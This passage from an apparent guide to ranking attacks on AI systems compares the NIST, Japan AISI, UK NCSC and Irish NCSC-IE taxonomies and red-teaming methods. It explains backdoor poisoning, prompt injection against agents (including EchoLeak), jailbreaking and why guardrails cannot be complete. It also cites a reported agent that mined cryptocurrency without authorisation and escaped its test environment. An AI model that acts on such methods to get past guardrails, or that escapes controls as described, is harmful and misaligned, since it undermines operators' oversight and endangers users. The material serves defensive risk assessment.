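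If customs officers labelled all the photographs themselves, the label limit would apply and the attack would be a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021). The courier would have to supply photographs of innocent-looking parcels that carried the sticker, and hope the network learned to associate the sticker with "release". This would probably work less well, but an officer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong with them.

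The attack needs two kinds of control, so the authority can block it by countering either one. It could look for repeated marks in the photographs before training, or have staff inspect any parcel with an unexplained sticker.

### What an assessor can take from it

An assessor can use the capabilities to rule out attacks. If the threat model gives the adversary only testing data control, ordinary evasion is still possible, but a backdoor attack isn't unless an accomplice can reach the training data. Two teams that start from the same threat model should be able to agree on which attacks are possible, even if they later rank them differently.

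The index gives assessors a precise way to refer to each attack. In a report, the code "NISTAML.023" is less ambiguous than the word "poisoning". The index contains 23 attack codes, and its entries link to the relevant passages. In slides about the 2025 edition, Vassilev also says the index should make it easier to build software for checking compliance.

The index was new in 2025. The 2023 edition, published in January 2024, focused on evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, according to SecurityWeek. The 2025 index has a heading for misuse but none for abuse. NIST also restructured the section on generative AI to reflect how businesses were using it, and Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) mentions a new overview of the stages in which generative models learn.

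NIST does not assign its codes consistently. Prompt injection has one code, NISTAML.018, under all four goals for generative AI, but model poisoning has three, depending on the heading. Even Vassilev, in a later paper, puts NISTAML.018 after "Misuse Violations", which has its own code, NISTAML.04. NIST's web page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* has also carried a notice since June 2025 about an error on the page where the index begins. An assessor should write the goal and the name of the attack beside the code.

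### What it leaves open

None of the categories covers how likely an attack is or what it costs. Vassilev and colleagues also don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how the system is used. They come closest to a ranking when they remark that black-box attacks are the most practical, since these attacks use interfaces that anyone can reach.

Attacks in the same category can take very different numbers of queries. The extraction campaign that Anthropic reported took thousands of times as many queries as some black-box evasion attacks, yet both count as query access. To judge whether a limit on queries would help, an assessor has to look up the number of queries separately or use a finer scale, such as the four levels of interaction described earlier.

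The choice of attacks also reflects what researchers have worked on. Vassilev and colleagues set out to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, but a widely studied attack isn't necessarily one that criminals often use. They leave conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other classifications, though they acknowledge that weaknesses in those computers can affect how much harm an attack does. The customs technician's change to the configuration file therefore has no obvious place in the index.

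### The November 2026 draft

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition as Special Publication 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft uses "SI" for AI because the government has told US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and defences against those attacks. This is a considerable shift from the 2025 edition. Its section on agent security took up less than a page, although a longer section covered indirect prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking.

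The draft has two indexes, a general one for attacks on AI systems and a new one for attacks on agents. Readers can use either to navigate the document and cite a particular attack. The main categories for describing an attacker are unchanged from 2025. The abstract of the new *Adversarial Machine Learning* still lists goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

Agents make those categories harder to apply, because an attacker can exploit an agent's access. Suppose an agent reads incoming email and can also open the payroll database. An outsider who can only send email might still get the payroll records if the agent obeys instructions hidden in a message. A threat model that lists only what the outsider can reach directly would miss this, so assessors should also list what the agent can reach.

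Agents can also do damage without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, when neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. Such an incident doesn't belong in a ranking of attacks, because it has no attacker whose goals or access a team could describe. But it may do just as much harm, and investigators may not know at first whether they are dealing with a control incident or an attack.

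### A proof about guardrails

When NIST released the 2025 edition, Vassilev told Nextgov/FCW that attacks were more numerous and powerful than the available defences. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) has since argued that guardrails, the filters and other checks that stop a system from responding to forbidden requests, can never be complete. Getting past guardrails is called jailbreaking. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST publicised it in June as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

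The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its operator has a policy on which prompts to block, and a checker accepts a statement about those prompts only if it can verify a proof of it.

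There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text to the front. For any number n, only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found that prompt, and output it. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For a large enough n, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short could output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

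Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this last step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The checker cannot verify a statement about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without verifying that statement. A filter that refused every prompt would stop every attack, though it would make the system useless. The conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, probably that the system must answer legitimate requests and cannot always tell them from harmful ones.

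Vassilev gives good informal reasons for this. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers can also disguise a request as a poem or a role-play, build up to it gradually over a conversation, or draw a forbidden word with keyboard characters.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Its proof is less convincing, because in one of its two cases the statement is false and the checker is right not to accept it. But the case for continuous monitoring would be sound without the theorems. Even with a length limit, there are too many possible prompts for any organization to test them all, and an operator can write only a tiny number of rules by comparison. Vassilev also cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

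NIST recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that operators update the guardrails against what the teams find, and that organizations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and a prompt that beat the old guardrails may fail against the new ones. Vassilev aims to make the search take more resources than attackers have.

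### What this means for a ranking made before deployment

If testers spend two weeks on a tax authority's chatbot and find no way past its guardrails, a jailbreak would probably take more than two weeks of similar effort to find, but that doesn't justify removing jailbreaking from the list. The effort required may fall sharply when someone publishes a new technique, or rise when the authority updates the guardrails. Vassilev says in NIST's announcement that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness in another system soon afterwards. Assessors should therefore date the ranking and revise it after any major change to their own system or when they hear of a successful attack on a similar one.

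The proof gives assessors a reason to pay more attention to the damage an attack could do. If they assume that someone will eventually get past the guardrails, a chatbot that can only quote public tax rules is a much smaller worry than one with the same guardrails that can change a taxpayer's bank details. The proof isn't a reason to rank prompt attacks above others, because it doesn't establish how many working prompts exist, how hard they are to find or how much harm they would do.

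The proof changes little for systems that take no prompts, such as the customs network. Rankings of attacks on them can still go out of date, for example when the customs authority retrains its network.

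## Japan's tables of attacks by attacker capability and model type

NIST divides AI systems into predictive and generative, which puts a decision tree that screens benefit claims in the same group as a neural network that recognises faces, even though researchers attack the two in different ways. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) sorts attacks more finely. For each published attack, its tables record what the attacker had to be able to do, the kind of data the model handled and the type of model. An assessor who knows these things about a system can look up attacks that researchers have carried out on similar ones.

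The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) is a government body set up in February 2024. It published the first edition of the document in March 2025 and the second, described here, in April 2026.

### Twelve attacks on four surfaces

Japan AISI classifies each attack by the part of the system the attacker mainly works on: the training process, the trained model, its inputs or its outputs. It then links the attack to 15 possible effects, grouped under confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping data and behaviour correct) and availability (keeping the system working).

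| Surface | Attack | What the attacker does | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model poisoning | Changes the model or its training program | All three |
| Training | Data poisoning | Adds harmful training data | All three |
| Model | Code injection | Hides code in a model file, which runs when someone loads it | Integrity |
| Model | Post-training manipulation | Retrains or trims a finished model to remove its safeguards or expose its data | Confidentiality, integrity |
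| Model | Side-channel | Observes or disturbs the hardware that runs the model | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Input | Evasion | Alters an input to cause a wrong output | Integrity, availability |
| Input | Energy-latency | Sends inputs that waste computing power | Availability |
| Input | Prompt injection | Gives a model hostile instructions, directly or through material it reads | All three |
| Input | Knowledge poisoning | Plants false material in the documents a model consults | Integrity |
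| Output | Model extraction | Copies the model from its outputs | Confidentiality |
| Output | Training and reference information gathering | Works out what is in the training data or reference documents | Confidentiality |
| Output | Prompt stealing | Reconstructs the prompt behind an output | Confidentiality |

The information-gathering attack has six subtypes, including membership inference.

Japan AISI assumes that an organisation already defends itself against conventional cyber attacks. It covers only attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. Stealing a model by breaking in through a faulty network device is out of scope, but stealing it by reading it out of a computer's memory is in scope because that is a side-channel attack.

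Many of the listed attacks require access to the model's internal information, which an attacker could get by stealing a copy of the model. The tables cover these attacks but not conventional break-ins, the most obvious way to steal a model, so an assessor needs another source on break-ins.

### A decision tree that outsiders can only query

Each row of the tables gives an attack, its effect, the attacker's capability, and the data and model types in the studies that demonstrated it. For example, the row for model extraction gives "model leakage" as the effect and "massive queries to the model" as the capability. It lists decision trees among the models for tabular data (records in rows and columns) and cites a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues for them.

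The benefits office described earlier uses decision trees on tabular data. Suppose an outsider can submit claims and see the results, but has no other access. The tables list four attacks that match this capability, data type and model type.

- **Model extraction** needs massive queries.
- **Membership inference** needs only the ability to submit inputs.
- **Attribute inference** also needs only inputs. The attacker already knows some facts about a person in the training data, such as age and gender from social media, and uses the model to infer a sensitive one.
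- **Model inversion** needs massive queries and would reveal only a typical member of a category.

The assessor can use the query requirement to narrow the list further. If the office accepts only one claim a month from each person, extraction and inversion become impractical unless the attacker recruits many other claimants. But Japan AISI doesn't say how many queries count as "massive", so the assessor has to check the cited study.

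The tables also don't show how much detail the attacker saw in each output. Inversion usually relies on confidence scores, but claimants learn only whether a claim went through, which makes inversion much harder. Some attacks don't need scores. One of the studies that Japan AISI added in 2026 covers membership inference from labels alone, against neural networks on tabular data.

Most of the other attacks do not apply. The office's system has no language model, so nobody can inject or steal a prompt, and it consults no documents that an attacker could poison. Data and model poisoning, code injection, post-training manipulation and side-channel attacks all need access that the outsider lacks. The tables list energy-latency attacks only for neural networks and language models. This is reasonable because a tree runs a limited number of tests on each claim, and no input can make it run more.

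The tables list a query-based evasion attack on decision trees, by Papernot and colleagues in 2017, but only for images, so a literal search would also exclude evasion. There is no good reason to exclude it, and it is probably the attack that matters most to the benefits office.

### Adding access

The list should grow when the attacker gains internal access or a route into the training data. In a literal search, it doesn't.

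| What the attacker can do | Attacks listed for decision trees on tabular data | Attacks listed for similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Submit queries | Model extraction; membership inference; attribute inference; model inversion | Evasion (decision trees on images) |
| Submit queries and see the model's internals | The same four | Property inference (decision trees on audio and network traffic) |
| Submit queries and add training data | The same four | Data poisoning (regression models and neural networks on tabular data) |
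| Distribute a malicious model file | Code injection | None needed, because the row covers any model and any data |

An attacker with access to the model's internals can try property inference, which tests whether the training data had a particular property. The attacker trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, then trains another model to distinguish the two groups by their internals and applies it to the target. There is no obvious reason this would work on decision trees trained on network traffic but fail on those trained on benefit claims.

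Internal access also makes evasion easier. A decision tree is a series of questions with fixed thresholds, such as whether a claim exceeds a certain amount. Anyone with the file can read the thresholds and see which answers lead to "accepted". Extraction becomes pointless because the attacker already has the model. Extraction would still appear in a search, since an attacker with the file can usually also send queries.

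An attacker who can tamper with the training data can poison the model. The tables list two versions of this attack for tabular data. In one, the attacker adds training data to make a linear regression model malfunction. In the other, the attacker adds data and then sends a large number of queries to a logistic regression model or neural network, whose responses leak information about the rest of the training data. Neither row mentions trees, but trees also learn from whatever examples they receive. If the office retrained its trees every year on past claims, it would be reckless to rule out poisoning just because the tables don't list it for trees.

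### Why cells are empty

Japan AISI warns in the tables that they summarise the literature and do not limit the data types or targets. An empty cell may mean that an attack cannot work, that nobody has tried it, or that the institute didn't include a paper in which somebody did.

The age of the papers on decision trees suggests that researchers have mostly been studying other types of model. All the entries that mention decision trees come from five papers published between 2015 and 2018. For the second edition, Japan AISI reviewed papers from four major security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 of them. None of the new entries mentions decision trees, and many concern language models and neural networks that process images.

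*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) gives an earlier, similar set of tables, with fuller explanations of the attacks and of defences against them. All three researchers work at Japan AISI, whose Japanese web page for the document, *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響*, describes the paper as an academic publication of the document's details. The paper's list of attacks falls between those in the document's two editions. It has the first edition's eleven main attacks and most of its names. It also includes data reconstruction, a subtype added to the document only in 2026, but not knowledge poisoning, the 2026 edition's twelfth attack. An assessor should take the list of attacks from the 2026 edition but can still use the paper to understand most of them.

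The 2026 edition fills several cells that were empty in the 2025 paper. For tabular data, the paper listed query-based attribute inference only against the simplest kinds of model, such as decision trees. The 2026 edition adds a study that used a massive number of queries against neural networks on such data. The paper also did not list malfunction as an effect of model poisoning, but the new edition lists it for neural networks on any kind of data.

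The capabilities required for an attack also changed. In the 2025 tables, an attacker needed either massive queries or access to the model's internals to evade an image classifier. The 2026 edition adds studies in which the attacker only needed to submit an input. In one of them, the attacker prepared the images on a different, publicly available model. If an assessor had used the 2025 tables to dismiss evasion because a system limited queries, the 2026 edition would have contradicted that conclusion. It was probably wrong already, because inputs altered to fool one model can also fool others.

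A filled cell shows that at least one team made the attack work in an experiment, but it gives no success rate. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that successful reconstruction by model inversion "can be highly conditional". The tables also contain small inconsistencies. For example, the 2026 edition lists the same 2018 study under ridge regression for membership inference but under logistic regression for attribute inference.

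Assessors should therefore rule out an attack because the adversary lacks a capability or the system lacks a component. If they rule it out because of the model type, they should have to give a technical reason, such as that a tree does a limited amount of work on any input. A missing row in the table isn't a technical reason. For the remaining gaps, they can check whether the difference from the nearest filled cell matters. For example, an attacker can change thousands of pixels in an image, but a claimant can't plausibly change their date of birth, so evasion may be harder on a benefits form than the image study suggests.

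### Methods, effects and other catalogues

Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method because they find that NIST's classification by goal describes some attacks more than once. For example, they use "prompt injection" for what others call jailbreaking, since "jailbreak" refers to the result rather than the method. Some categories still overlap in the 2026 edition. Planting a document for a language model to retrieve could count as prompt injection or knowledge poisoning, so two assessors might reasonably choose different rows.

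The paper also compares its list with a version of MITRE ATLAS that had no equivalent of attribute inference, property inference or prompt stealing. An assessor of the benefits office who started from that version would have missed one of the four attacks that the Japanese tables list for the office's trees.

The paper has a lookup table for assessors who start from a harm they want to prevent, but it is incomplete. Under "training data leakage" it lists only the information-gathering attacks, while the main table also links that effect to model poisoning, data poisoning and harmful retraining. The main table takes a little longer to use but is safer.

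### From a list to scenarios

Kiribuchi and colleagues suggest that their work can help red teams prioritise threats. Red teams can't do this from the tables alone, because the tables don't include likelihood or severity. A leak of training data gets the same label whether it exposes one person's age or a million medical records.

Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes how to make these judgements. Its latest edition, version 1.10, is for developers and providers of systems that use large language models. It refers readers to the list of known attacks. It doesn't formally cover decision trees, though much of the procedure would work for them.

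The red team starts with risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong, where and with what result. It maps the system, identifies the information that needs protection and decides how much each aspect of safety matters. For instance, a system that handles no personal information doesn't need strong privacy protection. An attack specialist then suggests possible weak points, data scientists and security staff judge whether attacking them is feasible, and managers and risk staff consider the consequences.

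Japan AISI offers an optional scoring scheme in an annex based on a trial of the method. The team gives feasibility and impact 3 points each for high, 2 for medium or 1 for low, then adds the two scores.

| Score | Feasibility of the attack | Impact on the system |
|---|---|---|
| High (3) | Common tools and known techniques are enough | Complete shutdown, or a direct leak of confidential information |
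| Medium (2) | The attacker needs basic technical knowledge and custom tools | Temporary loss of some functions, or a partial leak |
| Low (1) | The attacker needs advanced expertise, new techniques or special privileges | Minor disruption that staff can handle in normal operation |

A total of 5 or 6 is a high risk and requires action on the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is a medium risk, and the organisation may wait to act until it next replaces the system. A total of 2 is a low risk and requires no action.

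Japan AISI describes feasibility as the likelihood that an attack will occur, but the examples rate only how difficult the attack is. An easy attack that nobody has a reason to try would still score 3. The team records attackers' motives but doesn't use them in this score.

The scheme can also underrate attacks by insiders. An attack that needs special privileges is rated low in feasibility, so it cannot score above 4 however much damage it would do. That is reasonable for an outsider, but if the adversary in the threat model is an administrator who already has those privileges, the team should rate how hard the attack is for that administrator, in line with Sandia's rule of ranking by the adversary's access.

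The annex applies the method to a chatbot that answers employees' questions from a company's documents. It covers seven scenarios, and the stated rule is to test those rated medium or higher. Eight of the nine possible combinations of scores give such a rating. Six of the seven scenarios went on to testing, including malicious prompts, false material in the document store and an overload that stops the service. Two of the six need no attacker. In one, garbled input makes the chatbot unstable, and in the other, an administrator uploads a document that users shouldn't see.

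The team dropped the seventh scenario, in which employees exploit a mismatch in access rights to read restricted documents. It lowered the feasibility to low because the chatbot's environment didn't manage access rights. Under Japan AISI's matrix, high impact and low feasibility make a medium risk, but the team recorded "medium to low". Japan AISI presents the matrix only as an example, and a team may have good reasons to depart from it. The team should record those reasons, particularly when the lack of access management is itself a cause for concern.

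### From scenarios to an order of testing

The red team next turns each risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios, which specify where an attacker gets in and which techniques they combine. Japan AISI divides an attack on a language model into three stages. For a system that runs computer commands written by its language model, the team tests whether a malicious prompt gets past the input filters, whether the model then writes a harmful command, and whether the system runs it. If the system does not run the command, this attack does no damage, though the model may still have a weakness.

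When the team reaches a commercial model over the internet, it can usually do only black-box testing and cannot inspect the training data. One of the guide's examples excludes training data from the exercise for this reason. Poisoning would then be missing from the results only because the team couldn't test for it.

The team prioritises attack scenarios according to the time and money available, and checks that each is ethically, legally and socially acceptable. Its report must still include any high-risk scenario it decides not to carry out, just as a Sandia team must report what it could not assess.

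The tests themselves don't follow the order of risk. Different scenarios often use the same prompts, such as one that makes a model ignore its operator's instructions, so working through one scenario at a time would repeat a lot of work. Japan AISI recommends three steps:

1. Try a wide range of known prompts on the model, mostly with automated tools and without regard to any scenario. Experts check the apparent successes by hand, because the tools report many attacks as successful when they aren't.
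2. Adapt the prompts that worked to each attack scenario and to the system's design, starting from the harmful output that the attacker wants and working backwards.
3. Run the full attacks on the whole system, and change them in response to what happens.

This order saves time, but a prompt that fails in the first step may not be tried again. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so Japan AISI advises teams to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attempt.

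### Scoring the benefits office

The annex's matrix doesn't depend on language models, so an assessor could use it to rank the attacks on the benefits office's trees. The following ratings are invented but plausible for an outsider who sees only whether a claim was approved.

| Attack | Feasibility | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3: a claimant can reword or split a claim without special tools | 2: the office pays some false claims | 5 (high) |
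| Attribute inference | 1: difficult without scores | 3: it could reveal a disability | 4 (medium) |
| Membership inference | 1: difficult without scores | 2: it reveals that someone has claimed benefits | 3 (medium) |
| Model extraction | 1: it would take a great many claims | 1: a copy does little harm by itself | 2 (low) |
| Model inversion | 1: difficult without scores | 1: it shows only a typical suspicious claim | 2 (low) |

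Evasion ranks first, although a literal search of the tables would have left it out. The low score for extraction is less reliable, because a claimant who copied the tree could use it to plan evasion. Japan AISI recognises that one attack can be a step towards another, but the matrix scores each scenario separately. The assessor could treat "copy the tree, then use it to get a false claim accepted" as a single scenario, which would have the same impact as evasion but lower feasibility, for a total of 3.

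## The British attack classes and the Irish public-sector risk assessment

Japan's tables suit an assessor who already knows what an attacker can do, while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) starts from what the attacker wants. In a 2026 paper, the NCSC defines seven classes of attack on machine-learning models and links them to eight attacker goals. Its Irish counterpart, NCSC-IE, published an assessment the same year that covers AI risks across the whole public sector rather than attacks on a particular model.

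### Seven classes of attack

Diplo's news summary, *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants a common language for threat modelling. The NCSC's paper focuses on attacks that exploit a model's architecture, training or operation, rather than on broader cyber attacks. The attacks it covers can happen at any time from development to deployment, and can target hardware as well as software. Diplo names the attack classes without defining them, so the descriptions below use the terms' usual meanings.

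| Class | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Model characterisation | Learns how a model works, for example by querying it, and may build a copy |
| Model inversion | Works backwards from a model's outputs to its training data |
| Training data poisoning | Adds or alters training examples |
| Malicious model training | Trains or retrains a model to misbehave, with control over the training process as well as the data |
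| Model input manipulation | Crafts an input that makes the model misbehave |
| Model artifact manipulation | Alters the files that hold a finished model, or hides code in them |
| Model hardware attacks | Spies on or interferes with the chips and memory that run the model |

NCSC's guidance for developers, *Machine learning principles*, has only three types of attack: evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It counts prompt injection as evasion, which is one way to fill the gap in Sandia's classes. Prompt injection and evasion both probably belong under input manipulation in the new list. Editing a model file or tampering with a chip doesn't clearly fit any of the three older types, so the new list is better for assessors who worry about insiders and suppliers.

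### From goals to classes

Diplo names seven of the eight goals: studying a model (reconnaissance), making it perform worse, wasting its resources, hiding a behaviour in it, evading detection, extracting data and getting further into the surrounding system. A table in the NCSC's paper links each class of attack to one or more goals. Diplo doesn't list the links, but many are easy to work out. To extract data, an attacker could use model inversion or read the data from the hardware. To hide a behaviour, they could poison the training data, control the training or edit the finished model. To get into the wider system, they could hide code in a model file or inject a prompt into an agent that has access to other software.

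These goals are more specific than NIST's four. NIST would probably count degraded performance and wasted resources as availability violations, but the two need different tests. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers are moving away from conventional aims, such as gaining administrator rights, and towards slowing a system down, flooding it with false positives or making a model less accurate. At the customs authority in the earlier example, a slow network would delay the post, and a flood of false alarms would exhaust the officers who open parcels.

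Some of the eight goals, such as studying a model or planting a backdoor in it, are only steps towards something else. The assessor should rank these attacks by what the attacker would do next.

Take evading detection, in the sense of getting something past a model that is supposed to catch it. In the customs example, at least five of the seven classes could help someone get a parcel through:

- **Input manipulation:** a smuggler prints a misleading pattern on the box.
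- **Training data poisoning:** the courier company supplies photographs in which a green sticker always means "release".
- **Malicious model training:** a contractor who trains the network teaches it to ignore a certain kind of box.
- **Artifact manipulation:** a technician edits the finished model.
- **Hardware attacks:** someone with access to the server changes the model's parameters in memory.

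Model characterisation helps a smuggler indirectly, by providing a copy of the network to practise on. Inversion might show roughly what a suspicious parcel looks like, but a smuggler probably knows that already.

So the attacker's goal alone hardly shortens the list, and most of the narrowing comes from looking at the attacker's access. A smuggler who can only post parcels is limited to input manipulation and a slow, expensive form of characterisation. The map is most useful before the assessor looks at access, because it reminds them to consider the contractor and the server when the obvious worry is a printed box.

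Ranking the classes by the number of goals they serve would also be a mistake. Poisoning may serve four goals and inversion only one, but if the adversary wants patients' records, the other goals don't matter.

The goals also describe effects on a model more than harm to the people who rely on it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) criticises much of the research on adversarial attacks for the same focus, and proposes judging an attack by whether it defeats the system's operational objectives. For example, fooling the network achieves nothing if an officer opens every parcel anyway. Under the NCSC principles, designers should also consider the wider system, including what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose and how anyone would find out. According to the principles, the model can't be relied on to notice its own errors.

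### Limiting what an adversary knows

Reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack, and details of a model's performance, architecture and training data can all help an attacker. The NCSC has advised organisations to make reconnaissance harder since 2022, when it published the first edition of its guidance, *Principles for the security of machine learning*.

The main example is a transfer attack. Suppose a public body adapts an open-source model and names that model in a press release. An attacker can download the same model, develop an attack on it without touching the real system, and then try it on the adapted version. The attack has a good chance of working because the two models are so similar.

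Publishing research helps other developers, and reporting an attack responsibly helps them defend against the next one. The NCSC wants organisations to weigh these benefits against the risk of disclosure, ideally through a review before they release anything. The reviewers should include security staff, developers and non-technical experts, and should look at marketing material and privacy policies as well as academic papers. They should also consider how the organisation might use the model in future, because a harmless research project may become an operational system after the organisation has published every detail.

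This advice affects how an assessor fills in the "knowledge" part of a threat model. Secrecy may make an attack less likely, but it is a poor reason to rule one out. Former employees remember how systems work, and an agency cannot take back a published paper. The assessor should search public sources, as Sandia's method requires, and assume the adversary has found whatever the search turns up.

In the later edition, the NCSC also briefly discusses access, suggesting that a web-hosted system with public source code may need more defences than a closed one that people can reach only through a controlled interface. That is sensible, but it gives an assessor only two examples from many possible levels of access. Neither edition is meant as a checklist or a way to grade systems.

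### The under-researched classes

The NCSC calls for more research into malicious model training and model hardware attacks. According to Diplo, the NCSC also thinks weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated defences, which are not yet mature or widely deployed.

Recent work gives assessors some reason to take both classes seriously. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A department that downloads a ready-made coding model could therefore import the attack too. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that AI systems rely on many interconnected hardware components, and that an attacker who compromised any one of them might be able to change a model's weights.

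*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews attacks on models that run on users' own devices. It covers several ways to extract a model or sensitive data through hardware. An attacker may measure how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses, or read the device's memory directly. These attacks can bypass a system's other protections.

"Under-researched" means there is little evidence either way, so an assessor shouldn't read it as "unlikely". A red team may also lack the tools to test the attack. An attacker's access to the system is a better guide to likelihood. If customs officers carried the network on handheld scanners, a thief could steal one and examine it for months. Hardware attacks by outsiders would rank much lower if the network ran only in a guarded data centre.

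Assessors can also make the opposite mistake of concentrating on exotic attacks and neglecting ordinary ones. In BCS's interview *Securing the age of AI*, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, describes most recent "AI supply chain attacks" as traditional software compromises. The attackers exploited enthusiasm for AI and poor security, without using any new AI technique. An assessor who relied on the seven classes alone could easily miss such an attack. The NCSC recognises that standard security controls remain the foundation, and directs readers to the UK government's AI cyber security code. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary set of baseline provisions that the government intended as the basis for an international standard.

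### How NCSC-IE assessed the Irish public sector

NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) is mainly for senior managers who run technology in government departments. NCSC-IE worked in five phases. It reviewed standards, guidance and threat reports, then presented its design to GovCORE, its group of public-sector representatives. It surveyed the group, interviewed people from a selection of public bodies, and analysed the results. The survey went to 77 people, and the 12 who replied represented eight departments and four agencies.

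NCSC-IE gives no scale for likelihood or impact and does not score individual risks. The nearest equivalent is a survey question about how concerned people were, with the answers "not concerned", "somewhat concerned" and "very concerned" labelled low, medium and high. These ratings measure concern, which may have little to do with how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

Eleven of the 12 were concerned about shadow AI, meaning staff who use AI tools without approval. Six were very concerned about supply chain risk from AI vendors, but only two about model poisoning and no more than one about prompt injection.

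The survey is too small to support a ranking, since each respondent accounts for eight percentage points. The lack of alarm about prompt injection is particularly weak evidence because NCSC-IE found that few organisations monitor AI systems specifically, so many might not notice an attack.

NCSC-IE seems more worried about prompt injection than its respondents were. It describes prompt injection before the other eight threat types and cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot discovered in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and if Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, it could send private information from earlier chats to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. But NCSC-IE doesn't present the order of its threat types as a ranking, or explain how a department should weigh them against the survey.

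The Irish risk assessment puts management first. Its immediate priorities are to set rules for using AI, including tools that staff already use informally, and to identify the assets at risk. These assets include data, login systems, AI models, agents, working processes and suppliers. A separate table lists 23 risks across five phases of a system's life, from design to retirement, starting with "Missing AI Threat Model".

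Most of the 23 items are gaps in safeguards, such as slow patching or weak access controls, rather than attacks. An assessor can't rank them alongside evasion or extraction, but should still check for them because they change what an adversary can reach. For example, a weak login can give an outsider the same access as an insider.

### How much it covers access

NCSC-IE divides adversaries into state-aligned and non-state groups, describes their motives and resources, and reminds departments to consider insiders. It doesn't grade what an adversary knows about a model or can do to it. It discusses access mainly through invented scenarios. In one, state-sponsored hackers enter the development environment of a medical diagnostic tool and make it leak patients' records. In another, a disgruntled employee of an electricity grid operator alters past usage data, and the AI system's resulting forecasts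 cause power shortages.

These stories help managers see what could go wrong, but don't help them much in judging how likely it is. The hackers are inside the development environment almost from the start. An assessor of a real hospital's system would want to know how the hackers got in and how many other people could do the same.

One scenario has no clear attacker. Consultants choose a model for its cost and performance without realising that it favours a foreign state's view of the world, and the model gives a department bad diplomatic advice. This may be a serious risk, but the assessor can't judge the adversary's access without knowing whether anyone intended the bias.

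### Agents as assets and as risks

NCSC-IE lists agents as separate assets because they often hold powerful credentials and connect models to live systems. It warns against "excessive agency", giving an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. It advises organisations that are actively exploring agents to prioritise this risk. That makes more sense than a fixed rank for the whole public sector, since a department without agents doesn't face the risk.

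In its scenario about agents, a criminal exploits a vulnerability in the platform that coordinates a tax authority's agents, then makes them skip fraud checks, pay false refunds and hand over taxpayers' data. The damage spreads quickly because the agents act at scale.

The criminal in this scenario has to break into the platform, but an ordinary taxpayer might achieve something similar by hiding instructions in a document that the agents read. NCSC-IE covers this technique elsewhere, as indirect prompt injection, but doesn't connect it to this scenario. An assessor using the British classes would probably identify it sooner, under input manipulation. Whether the attacker has to break in matters for the ranking, because far more people can submit a tax return than can break into a government platform.

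NCSC-IE also cites a 2025 report of an agent that began mining cryptocurrency without authorisation and broke out of its test environment. Its developers described the behaviour as spontaneous. NIST and its partners would call this a control incident rather than an attack.

### Choosing attacks on one system

If the assessor of the benefits office's decision trees started from NCSC-IE's nine threat types, several would be irrelevant, such as prompt injection and excessive agency. The nine types also don't include evasion, which is probably the most important attack on the office.

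The omission is understandable, because NCSC-IE draws on two lists of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and both concern language models or agents. Cloud-based language models were also the most common use of AI in its survey. NCSC-IE says its list isn't exhaustive, but a busy assessor could easily treat it as if it were. With the British map, an assessor can get from "evading detection" to input manipulation almost at once.

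Unusual data or access can make a sector-wide list even less suitable. For example, a health agency might train a model on the records of 200 people with a rare disease and run it on an isolated computer, where six researchers can query it but cannot see the records. Shadow AI and vendors would be minor concerns for this system, even if they were major concerns in other departments. The assessor should probably start with membership inference, because confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they have the disease.

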